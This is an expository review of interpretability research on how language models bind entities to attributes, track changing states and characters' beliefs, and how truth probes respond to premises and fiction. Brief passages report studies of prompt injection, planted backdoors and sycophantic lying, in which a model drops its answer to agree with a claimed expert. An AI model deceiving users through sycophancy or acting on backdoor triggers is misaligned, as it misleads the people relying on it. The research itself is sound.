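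Before a model can track changes, it has to keep each fact attached to the right person. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, used passages that place Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, without naming either city. To name Bob's city, the model needs to connect Bob with Thailand, not France. Connecting entities (here, Alice and Bob) with their attributes (the countries) is called binding.

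Feng and Steinhardt proposed that the model adds a tag to the vectors of both members of a pair. If k is the number of the pair, then

entity vector = f(entity) + b(k)

attribute vector = g(attribute) + c(k),

where f and g encode the word itself and b and c encode the tag. When asked about Bob, the model finds the attribute whose tag matches Bob's.

They tested this on Meta's 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model by swapping the tags. They couldn't observe c(k) directly, but they could estimate the difference between the two tags. They averaged the vectors at the second country over many passages and subtracted the average at the first country, so the contributions of particular countries cancelled out. Adding this difference to the first country's vector and subtracting it from the second's should swap the tags and leave the countries unchanged. The table shows how often the model still preferred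 the answer that the original passage supports.

| Change to the activations | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Swap the countries' tags | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Swap the names' tags | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Swap both | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Add random vectors of the same length to the countries | 0.98 | 1.00 |

After either swap alone, the model placed Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. After both swaps, the names and countries matched again and the model gave its original answers. This is strong evidence that the swaps changed how the model matched names to countries, because if each swap had merely damaged the model, making both would not have restored the answers.

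The tags also seem fairly general. In passages with three people, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the tags with ones estimated from other kinds of passage. Accuracy was 0.71 with tags from passages about coloured shapes but only 0.47 with tags from short biographies, compared with 0.88 with tags from the original kind of passage and 0.33 by chance. Every sufficiently large LLaMA and Pythia model used such tags, but on one question-answering task the model bound its facts in another way.

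One tag per person isn't enough when a passage gives several facts about each. In "Jose was born in Austin and is now living in Berlin", both cities belong to Jose. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, found that the vector at each attribute encodes two numbers, one for the entity and one for the relation. If the passage has already introduced Sean, who is from Phoenix and lives in Perm, the four cities form a grid:

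| | Relation 1 (origin) | Relation 2 (residence) |
|---|---|---|
| Entity 1 (Sean) | Phoenix | Perm |
| Entity 2 (Jose) | Austin | Berlin |

In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a linear regression could read the entity and relation numbers almost perfectly from a few dimensions of the residual stream. Dai and colleagues then asked questions of the form "like Sean to Perm, Jose to?", which the model can answer by taking the relation from Perm and the entity from Jose. When they shifted the relation number at Perm by one, the logit of the original answer fell and the logit of the answer in the neighbouring cell of the entity-relation grid rose. Disturbing these dimensions lowered accuracy, while disturbing random ones had little or no effect.

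The grid reflects more than a count of mentions. When a passage listed the jobs a person had and then the ones he hated, the jobs within each group had similar positions. But the passages were synthetic, and Dai and colleagues don't explain how the model assigns the numbers while reading. They also note that other researchers have found models combining several binding mechanisms, so the tags are probably only part of how binding works.

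### Reading out what a passage states

An experimenter who can read the tags can list what a passage states without asking the model anything. *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) does this in stages. Given "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist.", the aim is to produce WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and WorksAs(Laura, physicist).

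1. Separate probes look for each kind of item, such as names, countries and jobs, in the model's activations.
2. A binding probe compares the items in the part of the activation space that holds the tags, and pairs those that match.
3. The pairs become propositions.

Feng and colleagues trained the probes on simple templates, but the probes still worked when the same kinds of facts appeared in short stories or in Spanish. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects that the method can only find propositions built from a fixed list of categories, so it could never reveal an unexpected one.

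Feng and colleagues' main result is that the propositions they decoded stayed faithful to the passage even when the model's answer did not. This held for all three causes of unfaithful answers they tested: instructions hidden in the prompt (prompt injection), a trigger planted in earlier training (a backdoor), and gender stereotypes. They concluded that models often represent a passage correctly but answer unfaithfully.

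Dai and colleagues describe the stereotype test, in which a passage states that the nurse lives in Singapore and the CEO in Canada, and that the person in Singapore is male and the person in Canada is female. The CEO is a woman, so a model that relies on stereotypes will wrongly favour a man. Their own method identified the right person with an accuracy of 0.95 when the passage agreed with the stereotype and 0.94 when the two conflicted. The stereotype therefore had almost no effect on what the method read from the model, though it may still affect the model's answer.

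This is the clearest evidence so far that contextual truth has its own representation, since what the probes read matches the passage even when an association from training favors a different answer. But that association is a stereotype about CEOs, not a stored fact about this one, and the model has no stored knowledge of Alice or Greg. The examples don't include a passage that directly contradicts stored knowledge, such as one that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, so they don't show whether the tags would still match the passage in that case. The propositions also don't record framing, so LivesIn(Greg, Italy) looks the same whether the passage states that Greg lives in Italy or only supposes it.

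### A right probe and a wrong answer

Feng and colleagues concluded that the fault lies somewhere between the representation and the answer. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) examined this gap using simpler prompts and copies of Pythia saved at different points in its training. Each prompt listed several names with a task for each, followed by distracting text and a request for one person's task.

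The fully trained 1.4-billion-weight Pythia model answered 61% of the prompts correctly. On the prompts it got wrong, a probe recovered the right task 95.3% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing among the six listed tasks. In another set of trials, pushing the residual stream from the model's answer towards the probe's raised accuracy from 32.3% to 75.3% in the fully trained model, but slightly lowered it early in training.

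When a probe finds the right answer in a model's internal state but the model answers wrongly, it does not follow that the model lost the answer before the output. Ravulapalli and Chadha give an example. Suppose a model chooses between A and B and always gives A a score of 0. It gives B a score of −1 when B is right and −2 when A is right. The model always answers A, yet anyone who sees its scores can tell which answer is right. A probe on its internal state would be correct on every error, although no information is lost before the output.

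They tested for such a loss by training one decoder on the final vector and another on the model's scores for the possible answers. On the fully trained model's errors, the first decoder was right 14.0% of the time and the second 18.1%, so the internal state showed no detectable advantage. Both figures are poor and the training sets were small, so this is weak evidence that nothing was lost. Still, the same caution applies to the stereotype test, where faithful propositions show that the information is available in the activations but not where the answer goes wrong.

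### When the contents of a box change

Binding explains how a model stores facts that stay fixed. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies passages that list the contents of seven boxes, then describe objects being added, removed or moved, and end with a phrase such as "Box 1 contains the". Its main results come from CodeLlama-13B, a model trained on a lot of program code.

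If the model kept a running world state, a probe at the end of the passage should be able to find every object's box. For objects that the passage mentioned, the accuracy of such probes stayed below 0.3, where chance was about 0.12. Probes that predicted only whether an object was in the box under discussion reached almost 0.9, where chance was 0.5. The model also recorded which objects the passage mentioned, but did not group them by box. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model gathers the relevant facts only when the final phrase identifies the box.

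They also checked whether, at that point, the model applies the changes one after another from layer to layer. If it did, the box's earlier contents should be easiest to read in earlier layers. They were not, which suggests that the model combines the changes in parallel.

The model adds an object to a box in much the same way as it binds the original contents, but it handles removal crudely. It marks the object as removed, which later makes the object a less likely answer for any box. A probe could also read a mark at the box number, but erasing that mark had no effect on the removed object, whereas erasing the mark at the object's name restored it as an answer.

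This works in the standard test because each kind of object appears only once. Tang and colleagues predicted that it would fail in three situations the test does not include, and measured how often the models wrongly left the object out.

| Situation | Example | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal from a box that doesn't contain the object | The hat is in Box 3. Remove the hat from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 84% | 49% |
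| Two boxes with the same kind of object | Boxes 0 and 3 both hold a pill. Remove the pill from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 56% | 27% |
| An object that returns | Remove the peach from Box 1. Put the peach in Box 0. What is in Box 0? | 62% | 1% |

Erasing the mark fixed between 59% and 74% of the failures in the first two situations, which supports the explanation. It worked less well for returning objects, where the model also has to get the order of events right.

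The results seem to contradict those on beakers, but the models read text differently. The encoders of BART and T5 read the whole passage at once, so the vector for a word in the opening description can reflect instructions that come later. CodeLlama and Llama read from left to right, so their vectors for the opening description are fixed before any object moves. They would have to store an updated state at later words, and Tang and colleagues didn't find one when they probed there. BART and T5 had also been trained to continue these passages, where the state of every beaker can matter. That training can't be the whole explanation, since 38.9% of the complete game states could still be recovered from T5 without it.

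Ravulapalli and Chadha found a similar pattern on the boxes task. Their probes recovered the boxes' initial contents with an accuracy of 0.54 to 0.87, but the contents after the changes with an accuracy of only 0.00 to 0.29. Their probes did better on short Python programs, often recovering a variable's updated value in six models even when the model answered incorrectly. These probes read the position where the question ends, so the models may have computed the value only when asked.

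A linear probe can miss a state that the model spreads over many positions or encodes in a more complicated way, so negative results don't rule out a world state that the model updates as it reads. The positive evidence in left-to-right models supports a weaker claim, that they keep tagged records of what individual sentences state and combine them when a question requires it. A model that writes out its reasoning can also update the state in the text it writes, so these failures may matter less in practice for such models.

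### What a character believes

A character can also be wrong about what is true in the story. In one example, Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker replaces it with almond milk. "The milk pitcher contains almond milk" is then true whether or not Noor sees the swap, but she believes it only in the version where she does.

In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) gave Mistral-7B-Instruct stories about a character, each followed by a statement, and trained probes on the model's attention heads. Some probes predicted whether the statement was true according to an all-knowing observer, and others whether it was true according to the character. Probes on many heads could predict the observer's view. For the character's view, probes on most heads did no better than guessing, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were more than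 80% accurate.

The result for the character is more informative. An observer's label depends only on which milk the statement names, at least in the example, so a probe could succeed by recognising the milk that arrived with the swap. Noor accepts "almond" if she saw the swap and "oat" if she didn't, so predicting her view requires both the statement and what she saw.

Zhu and colleagues tested whether the model uses these representations by shifting the heads' activations in the direction for statements that are true for the character and false in the story. When the character had missed the event, Mistral's accuracy on questions about her belief rose from 33% to 66%. When she had seen it, accuracy fell from 95% to 85%. The share of stories for which Mistral answered both versions correctly rose from 31% to 58%, so the model did more than switch to the outdated answer. In DeepSeek's 7-billion-weight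 model, that share rose only from 37% to 38%, because losses on one version offset gains on the other.

Zhu and colleagues call the observer's view the model's own belief, but it is better described as contextual truth, since Noor's pitcher exists only in the story. A test could separate a character's belief, truth in the story and truth in the world by using a story in which the Eiffel Tower is in Rome and a character thinks it is in Madrid. A probe for the model's own belief should then pick "Paris", not "Rome" or "Madrid". All these stories involve characters the model reads about, and a model that speaks as a character is a separate case.

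*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) suggests how a model works out what a character believes. The stories in the study have two characters who each change an object and may not know what the other did. Suppose Ana fills a bottle with tea and Ben fills a cup with milk. When asked what Ana thinks is in the bottle, the model first uses its tags to find which of the two drinks goes with Ana and the bottle. This gives it another tag, which it uses to retrieve the word "tea". Prakash and colleagues call each retrieval a lookback.

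If the story adds that Ben watched Ana, a further lookback retrieves what Ana did and adds it to what Ben knows. On this account, the model can work out Ben's view from who did what and who was watching, using the same kind of tags that connect Alice with France. It therefore doesn't need a complete copy of the story's world for each character.

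## A premise stated before a claim, as read by truth probes

The tags that connect Greg with Italy record what a passage states, but not whether it is true. Truth probes do score whether a statement is true, and researchers usually train them on isolated statements, with nothing else in the prompt that bears on the answer. Suppose the prompt now includes a sentence that supports or undermines a statement, placed just before it. If the probe's score stays the same, the probe seems to read world truth as the model stored it. If the score changes, the probe's direction also carries at least some contextual truth.

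Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, ran this test on two Llama 2 models, with 7 and 13 billion weights, and on OLMo-7B with and without instruction tuning. One of their two datasets was EntailmentBank, which pairs school science questions with facts that support the right answer. One question asks why fog reduces visibility. The claim to be scored is that "Light is scattered by water droplets in the air" is a correct answer, and it follows a premise in one of five conditions:

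| Condition | Score of the claim | Example of the premise |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmed | p(h; q⁺) | The statement "Fog is made of water droplets." is correct. |
| Denied | p(h; q⁻) | The statement "Fog is made of water droplets." is incorrect. |
| Scrambled | p(h; q̃) | The statement "Biy ax pxss mh cqbsx kmasluhk." is correct. |
| Unrelated | p(h; q′) | The statement "Difficulty seeing means visibility decreases." is correct. |
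| Removed | p(h) | (none) |

The probe takes the residual stream activation h at the full stop that ends the claim and computes p = σ(h · θ), where θ is the truth direction and σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. Schouten and colleagues found θ in four ways. Mass-mean probing subtracts the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones. Logistic regression fits θ to labelled examples. The other two methods use no labels, only pairs of a statement and its denial. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) looks for a direction on which the pair's two probabilities add up to 1 without both being near 0.5. Contrast-consistent reflection (CCR), their own variant, treats the two activations as mirror images. They added it because CCS often failed to converge to a good solution.

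They trained each probe twice, once on claims with no premise and once on claims that followed an affirmed premise. If a model represented world truth and contextual truth in independent directions, a premise added at test time should not change the output of a probe trained without premises.

### The premise effect and the four errors

Schouten and colleagues define the premise effect as the change in a claim's score when an affirmed premise comes before it:

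PE = p(h; q⁺) − p(h)

A supporting premise should make PE positive, and a premise that contradicts the claim should make it negative. They then define four errors, each as a multiple of PE so that they can compare probes that respond strongly to premises with probes that respond weakly:

- E1 = |p(h; q̃) − p(h)| / |PE| is how far a scrambled premise moves the score. It should be 0, because gibberish is not evidence.
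- E2 = |p(h; q′) − p(h)| / |PE| is the same for an unrelated premise.
- E3 = max((p(h; q⁻) − p(h)) / PE, 0) is positive when denying a premise moves the score in the same direction as affirming it.
- E4 = |p(h; q⁻) − p(h; q⁺)| / |PE| is how much it matters whether the prompt affirms or denies the premise.

E3 and E4 correspond to two policies that a model could follow. If it accepts whatever the prompt asserts, denying that fog is made of water droplets should lower the score of the claim about droplets, or at least not raise it, so E3 should be 0. If it relies instead on what it has learned about fog, the words "correct" and "incorrect" should make no difference, so E4 should be 0. Both policies are defensible because nothing in the prompt shows whether a denial is a supposition or a mistake. A probe can't score 0 on both errors unless PE is also 0.

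Schouten and colleagues write the own-view policy as a sum over the premise's two possible truth values. By the rules of probability, this sum equals the probability of the claim with no premise, so a perfectly consistent model with this policy would give the claim the same probability whether or not the premise was stated. A real model might still change its probability, because reading about droplets could lead it to use a relevant fact it would otherwise have neglected.

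### One probe in Llama2-7b

Logistic regression at layer 16 gave the most accurate of the probes trained on EntailmentBank without premises. It had never seen a premise in training, yet its average scores changed a great deal with them:

| | Premise affirmed | Premise denied |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that the premise supports | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Claims that the premise contradicts | 0.24 | 0.41 |

With no premise, the average was 0.50. If we treat the averages in the first row as the scores of a single claim, PE is 0.78 − 0.50 = 0.28, E3 is (0.59 − 0.50) / 0.28 = 0.32, and E4 is (0.78 − 0.59) / 0.28 = 0.68. This would put the probe between the two policies.

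The errors that Schouten and colleagues report for this probe are quite different, with E3 at 0.21 and E4 at 1.36. They calculated the errors for each claim and then averaged them, leaving out extreme values. The average of 0.50 also seems to cover both kinds of claim. Supported claims are the right answers to school science questions, so they probably score above 0.50 even without a premise. If one starts at 0.65, PE is only 0.13. Denying the premise lowers the score to 0.59, so E3 is 0 and E4 is 0.19 / 0.13 = 1.46, which is much closer to the reported figure. On this reading, the probe mostly takes assertions as true. The comparison between 0.78 and 0.59 doesn't depend on the starting point, since the claims are the same and only the word "correct" or "incorrect" differs.

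The other dataset, SNLI, gave nearly the opposite result. Its premises describe a picture that the model can't see, such as four children playing in water, and the claim might be that the children are wet. A logistic regression probe at layer 21, trained with affirmed premises, gave supported claims 0.90 after an affirmed description and 0.81 after a denied one. Its E3 was 0.79 and its E4 was 0.28. Llama can't have a view about a picture it has never seen, so the policy of relying on one's own view is an unlikely explanation, even though it would produce similar values. The probe had more likely learned to detect whether a claim fits the preceding text, which was enough to classify claims after affirmed premises, and largely ignored the word "incorrect". A low E4 can therefore mean that a probe is insensitive to denial, rather than that the model is weighing the premise for itself.

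SNLI also has the known flaw that a classifier can often guess the label from the claim alone. CCR without premises reached 63% accuracy on SNLI while barely responding to premises.

### Why gibberish moves the score

E1 for the layer-16 probe was 1.04, so a scrambled premise moved its score about as far as a real one did. E2 was 0.90. Training on affirmed premises improved both, to 0.52 and 0.58 for the best logistic regression probe, but a scrambled premise still had about half the effect of a real one.

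Part of the explanation is that the errors are divided by PE. A claim that the model already scores highly has little room to rise, so its PE is small. If its PE is 0.13, a disturbance of 0.13 in either direction gives an E1 of 1. CCR on the same data is an extreme case, because its scores for supported claims averaged only 0.55 even with an affirmed premise, and its E1 was 1.04.

The scrambled premise also keeps some meaning, because it retains the frame 'The statement "..." is correct', which closely resembles the sentence the probe scores next. A probe trained without premises had no training examples with a line between the question and the claim, so any extra line could shift the activations away from those it was trained to classify. The improvement after training on affirmed premises fits this explanation, although those probes also have a larger PE.

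The unrelated premises in EntailmentBank are a weaker control than their name suggests, because they are facts that the dataset's creators ranked as potentially relevant and then left out of the explanation. For the question about fog, one of these premises is that clouds and dust block visible light, which could reasonably affect a reader's answer.

In Llama2-13b, logistic regression without premises had an E1 of 1.80 at the layer where it was most accurate, which was worse than in the smaller model.

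### What instruction tuning changed

In the later layers, the instruction-tuned version of OLMo-7B made relatively more E4 errors than the base version, and its scores depended more on whether the prompt affirmed or denied the premise. Schouten and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true, even when they conflict with its own evaluation.

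The tuned model might also just be better at understanding "incorrect", which would raise E4 too. This comparison covers only one pair of models. Fouilhé and colleagues compared many more and found that post-training made some models follow a false capital more often and others less often.

### Moving the premise along the truth direction

The scores show that premises affect where a claim lies along the truth direction, but not whether this effect depends on the premise's own position along it. To test this, Schouten and colleagues kept the text the same and changed the activations of Llama2-13b in layers 8 to 14. At the word "correct" in an affirmed premise, and at the full stop after it, they shifted the residual stream backwards along θ by the distance between the average true and the average false statement. They then scored the claim that followed, using the same θ.

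The scores of supported claims fell by at most about ten percentage points, and those of contradicted claims rose. This is good evidence that the model uses the premise's position to evaluate the claim, because a push that only carried over into later words would have lowered the scores of both kinds of claim. The effect was larger for the mass-mean and CCR directions than for logistic regression.

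The push changed the score by ten points, less than half the effect of denying the premise in words. That denial lowered the scores of supported claims by 23 to 28 points in the best probes trained with premises on this model. The researchers measured only the probe's score, not the model's answers.

### How far the truth vector turns

Schouten and colleagues kept a direction fixed and measured how scores moved along it. *How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026) tested whether the direction itself also changes when a prompt includes context, using four newer models with 3 to 12 billion weights.

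For each statement they wrote four prompts, which told the model to support or to refute the statement, with or without a relevant text. They recorded the residual stream just before the model began its answer, and labelled each answer true or false by the facts. The truth vector v for a statement is the activation before the true answer minus the activation before the false one. If v_c is this vector with context and v_nc without it, the two measures are

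cos θ = (v_c · v_nc) / (|v_c| |v_nc|)

r = |v_c|² / |v_nc|²

In this study θ is an angle, not a direction. It is 0° if context leaves the vector pointing the same way and 90° if the vectors with and without context are perpendicular. A ratio r above 1 means that context moves the true and false activations further apart. The ratio uses squared lengths, so a value of 1.34 means that context makes the vector about 16% longer.

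In all four models, θ was close to 90° in the early layers and then dropped sharply, though never to zero. It reached its lowest point around layer 15 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-Nemo-12B, and at layers 20 to 25 in the two smaller models. In the last layers it usually stayed flat, but for texts that contradicted stored knowledge it rose again in every model except the smallest.

The contradicting texts come from ConflictQA, a dataset that also includes texts that agree with stored knowledge. Adarsh and colleagues compared both kinds of text with a control that paired each statement with another statement's text. The table shows the results in the final layer. A positive angle means that the statement's own text turned the vector further than the control did.

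| Model | Extra turn, conflicting text | Extra turn, agreeing text | r, conflicting text | r, agreeing text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +13.0° | −10.3° | 1.20 | 1.34 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | +12.5° | +0.1° | 0.98 | 1.02 |
| Qwen3-4B | −0.8° | −9.1° | 0.98 | 1.06 |
| SmolLM3-3B | +2.0° | −1.8° | 1.26 | 1.16 |

By this measure, conflicting texts turned the vector further than agreeing ones in every model, though the difference is small in SmolLM3. The conflicting texts are longer on average (82 words against 51), but the control texts come from the same sets, so text length is unlikely to explain the pattern. Adarsh and colleagues suggest that an agreeing text and the model's memory reinforce one direction, while with a conflicting text two signals compete through the later layers. They also found that the two larger models mostly distinguish relevant from irrelevant texts by the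 vector's angle, and the two smaller ones by its length, perhaps because smaller models have fewer dimensions in which to keep directions apart.

However, neither measure depends on which answer is true. For a true statement, v is the supporting activation minus the refuting one, and for a false statement it is the reverse. The label is the same with and without context, so a wrong label would flip both vectors and leave θ and r unchanged. Adarsh and colleagues measured how context changes the difference between the model's activations when it is about to support a statement and when it is about to refute it. This difference may well be sensitive to conflict, like the signals that conflict probes detect, but a turn of 13° doesn't show that the model's representation of truth has turned by 13°.

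Other parts of the study do use the labels. Probes trained across many statements separated true from false best in the middle layers. With context in the prompt, pushing activations along the average truth direction reversed every answer in three of the models. In Qwen3-4B, this reversed every answer with agreeing texts but only 11% with conflicting ones.

Two features of the data also limit the comparison between conflicting and agreeing texts. The researchers kept only statements for which a model followed all four instructions. With context in the prompt, Llama did so for 51% of the statements with conflicting texts and 41% of those with agreeing texts. The dataset's creators also designed it around the knowledge of larger models, so a text meant to contradict what SmolLM3 has learned may concern something it never learned.

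### From bare facts to answers about a passage

The probes that Bao and colleagues trained on bare facts also test whether one direction represents both kinds of truth. They mostly transferred to answers about a passage, but the passages were accurate, so stored facts alone could often have been enough for the probes to succeed.

The summaries of news articles in their tests are a partial exception, since a summary can describe an event that the model never learned about. But the true summaries came from the original dataset and the false ones from a collection of faulty machine-written summaries, so a probe could succeed partly by detecting differences in how the two groups were written.

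Bao and colleagues also put five worked examples before each multiple-choice question on general knowledge, and in one version they deliberately made three of the five answers wrong. The probes did almost equally well with this version and with five correct examples. The researchers conclude that a probe scores the final question and answer, with whatever came before serving as context.

This seems to contradict the high E1 and E2 errors, where irrelevant text had a large effect. The discrepancy probably comes from the measurements. Bao and colleagues measured AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores. If the earlier text raised the scores of right and wrong answers by the same amount, AUROC would stay the same, but E1 and E2 would count the change. The wrong examples were also about other questions, so unlike a denied premise, they gave no reason to change the answer.

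*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares the truth probes that Marks and Tegmark published in 2023 with a baseline classifier that uses only the wording of a statement. Both were trained on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another, then tested on statements about what Spanish words mean. The baseline scored 0.49, no better than guessing, while the probes scored 0.97 in models with 13 and 70 billion weights, so wording can't explain the probes' transfer to the new topic.

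Other transfers were much worse. After training only on "larger than", the wording classifier got every "smaller than" statement wrong. The 13-billion-weight model's probe got 93% of them wrong, and the 70-billion-weight model's got 45% wrong. So the smaller model's probe had mostly learned something about the numbers that correlates with truth in one kind of sentence and with falsehood in the other. For questions about a passage, the corresponding baseline would choose each answer just by counting the words it shares with the passage. Bao and colleagues compare their probes only with random guessing.

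### Whether the two kinds of truth share a direction

The evidence favours a direction partly shared between stored facts and information from context. In Llama2-7b, Schouten and colleagues found no layer where a probe was both accurate and insensitive to premises. Even probes trained only on bare claims responded to premises, so the direction they found doesn't represent only stored facts. Probes trained with premises responded more strongly, which suggests that some of what a model computes from context lies outside that direction.

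Contextual truth and world truth rarely disagree in this evidence, which weakens it. The premises in EntailmentBank are true, so affirming them supports the answer that is already correct. Only the denials could create a disagreement, and many of them leave it unclear what holds in the context. If fog isn't made of water droplets, it could be made of ice crystals or smoke. For a question about tree trunks, one denied premise is that providing support is a kind of function, and it's hard to imagine a world where this is false. SNLI avoids these problems, but its claims have no truth value outside the context. ConflictQA sets texts against known facts, but Adarsh and colleagues' two measures ignore the labels.

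One possibility that fits all of the results is that the direction represents what holds given everything the model has read so far, and reflects stored knowledge where the text doesn't settle the matter. Another is that the model has separate but overlapping directions for truth in context and truth according to stored knowledge, like the directions for validity and plausibility that Bertolazzi and colleagues found. To help distinguish these possibilities, an experimenter could train a probe on factual statements without a premise, tell the model that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, and score the claims that it is in Italy and in France. If both kinds of truth share a single direction, the score for Italy should rise to the level of an ordinary true statement and the score for France should fall to that of a false one. If there are two overlapping directions, the scores should move only part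 of the way.

Even after a complete reversal, the model could still represent the tower's real location in some other direction. One could look for it by training a second probe on claims whose truth in the text differs from their truth in the world, labelled by the latter.

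## Well-known fiction and impossible events

"Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" is true in *The Lord of the Rings*, and a model can classify it correctly from its stored knowledge of the book, without a premise in the prompt. Only the name "Frodo" indicates the fictional context.

It is debatable whether a sentence like "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" is true or false of the real world. Frodo never existed, so one could call it false, but then "Frodo did not carry the One Ring to Mordor" ought to be true, which sounds just as odd. One could also say that neither sentence is true or false of the real world. Bao and colleagues avoid the problem by counting fictional information under contextual truth, not factuality. Researchers who train probes on fiction have to label each sentence, and they have chosen different labels.

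### Asking a model whether fiction is true

The simplest approach is to ask the model directly. In *Assessing Language Models' Worldview for Fiction Generation*, Khatun and Brown (2024) gave nine models, from Mistral-7B to GPT-4 Turbo, 885 statements, of which 83 were fiction and the rest facts, conspiracy theories, controversies, misconceptions and stereotypes. They asked about each statement in several wordings, including "Is this true?" and "Is this true in the real world?". They expected a model to give the same answer to every wording, reasoning that it needs a stable picture of the world before it can alter that picture to write a story.

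They judged the responses by reading them and report trends instead of percentages. No model was perfectly consistent. Mistral-7B agreed that Canadian butter had changed in consistency in 2021 when asked "Is this true?", but denied it when the user claimed to believe it. Only GPT-4 Turbo and the small model zephyr-7b-alpha gave reasonably stable answers.

For fiction, though, giving the same answer every time may be the wrong standard. The best answers about Frodo are arguably "yes" to the plain question and "no" to the one about the real world, and this test would count that pair as a contradiction. Khatun and Brown found the most inconsistency on controversies and misconceptions, but don't report how often a model's answers about fiction changed between these two wordings.

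Khatun and Brown also asked four of the models for short stories in which a given statement was true. The stories from fictional statements all had the same plot, in which unicorns don't exist until someone finds one in the jungle. None took place in a world where unicorns had always been ordinary. Khatun and Brown took this as a sign that the models lacked a story world they could alter, but the plot could equally be common in training text. The models date from 2023, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

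### Five kinds of truth

Truth probes offer a way to study fiction without depending on how a model interprets a question. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, compared fictional truth with four other kinds:

| Kind | True example | False example |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides. | A triangle has four sides. |
| Empirical | Paris is the capital of France. | Berlin is the capital of France. |
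| Logical | 99 < 100 | 99 < 90 |
| Fictional | Captain America's real name is Steve Rogers. | Captain America's real name is Tony Stark. |
| Ethical | A correct verdict on whether an action is wrong | The opposite verdict |

Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote the true statements for the first four kinds, then turned them into false ones by negating them, changing a number or swapping in wrong information. The researchers removed poor examples by hand, which left about 1,200 statements of each kind, half of them true. They took about 4,000 ethical examples from an existing dataset. Every statement except the ethical ones appeared as the model's reply to the request "Please tell me a fact", and nothing indicated that some came from stories.

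The labels for fictional statements follow the fiction, so "Peter Pan can fly" counts as true and "Peter Pan cannot fly" as false. Judged against the real world, neither sentence has a truth value on one view, and the second is true on another. A probe that learned only real-world truth from statements about Paris should therefore either fail on fiction or label a statement and its direct negation the wrong way round.

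Ying and colleagues trained logistic regression probes to separate true from false statements of five kinds, using Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct's activations at layer 33 of 80, averaged over the words of each statement. Within each kind, the AUROC was above 0.95. Probes trained on any one kind also worked well on the others, with an AUROC of 0.99 from definitional to empirical statements. Probes trained on facts could separate true from false statements about fiction, and vice versa. But the same probes reached only about 0.55 on sycophantic lying, where the model gives up its original answer to agree with a user who claims to be an expert.

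These results suggest that the probes track more than real-world truth. The results are consistent with a direction for what holds in whichever context a sentence evokes, which is the real world for Paris and the comics for Captain America. But they are also consistent with a direction for word association, since "Steve Rogers" almost certainly follows "Captain America's real name is" far more often than "Tony Stark" does.

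Ying and colleagues' examples also concern characters who exist only in fiction, so the fiction never contradicts a well-known fact. "Martians have invaded England" would be a harder case, because it is true in H. G. Wells's *The War of the Worlds* but false in the real world. Without a framing, it isn't clear which label the sentence should have.

### What fictional truth shares with other kinds

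When probes trained on two kinds of truth both work on each other's statements, one would expect their directions to be similar. For most pairs, however, the cosine between them was close to zero. Ying and colleagues explain this by the way activations vary. The vectors have 8,192 dimensions, but nearly all the variation lies in fewer than 100. Two probes can differ greatly in the other dimensions without ever disagreeing about a statement. They therefore used a cosine that takes the variation into account:

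cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = (w_A · Σw_B) / √((w_A · Σw_A)(w_B · Σw_B))

Here w_A and w_B are the two probes' directions, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, which records how much they vary along each dimension and how the dimensions vary together. Suppose the activations have two uncorrelated dimensions, with a variance of 100 in the first and 0.01 in the second, and the probes' directions are (1, 3) and (1, −3). The ordinary cosine is −0.8, as if the probes were nearly opposites. The adjusted cosine is 0.998, because nearly all the variation in both probes' scores comes from the first dimension, where their directions agree.

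Across pairs of datasets, the adjusted cosine explained 98% of the variation in how well a probe transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. An ordinary cosine near zero is therefore weak evidence that a model represents two kinds of truth separately.

Good transfer doesn't rule out separate representations either. To look for them, Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all their datasets at once, removed its direction from the activations, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this several times. The first direction classified every dataset with at least 0.85 accuracy. They then removed directions that only some datasets share, including a set common to definitional, empirical and fictional statements. Finally, they trained probes on what remained, using one kind of statement at a time. Most of the resulting directions separated true from false statements of their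 own kind but did little better than guessing on the others.

Ying and colleagues also erased everything that a linear probe could use to classify one kind of truth, then retrained probes on the other kinds. These probes still did almost perfectly on their own kind, but each transferred to some kinds and failed on others. They conclude that truth directions range from ones that work for every kind of statement to ones that work for a single kind, and that most of the shared information is common to some kinds but not all.

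This evidence suggests that language models represent truth in fiction partly as they represent factual truth and partly in a separate way. The shared part is better established, because a direction that separates true from false statements only in fiction could reflect how Gemini wrote the false ones. For example, Gemini sometimes borrowed a name from another character, as it did with Tony Stark. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that statements written by a model may contain such cues.

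Their interventions don't show what the fictional part does, because they tested the model only on factual questions about the real world. They pushed the activations of an 8-billion-weight Llama model along the different directions while it answered 1,024 of these questions. The effects were small. Directions specific to one kind of statement raised the log-probability of the right answer relative to a wrong one by an average of 0.05, which is an increase of about 5% in relative probability. The general direction lowered the same log-probability by 0.07.

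### Events that could not happen

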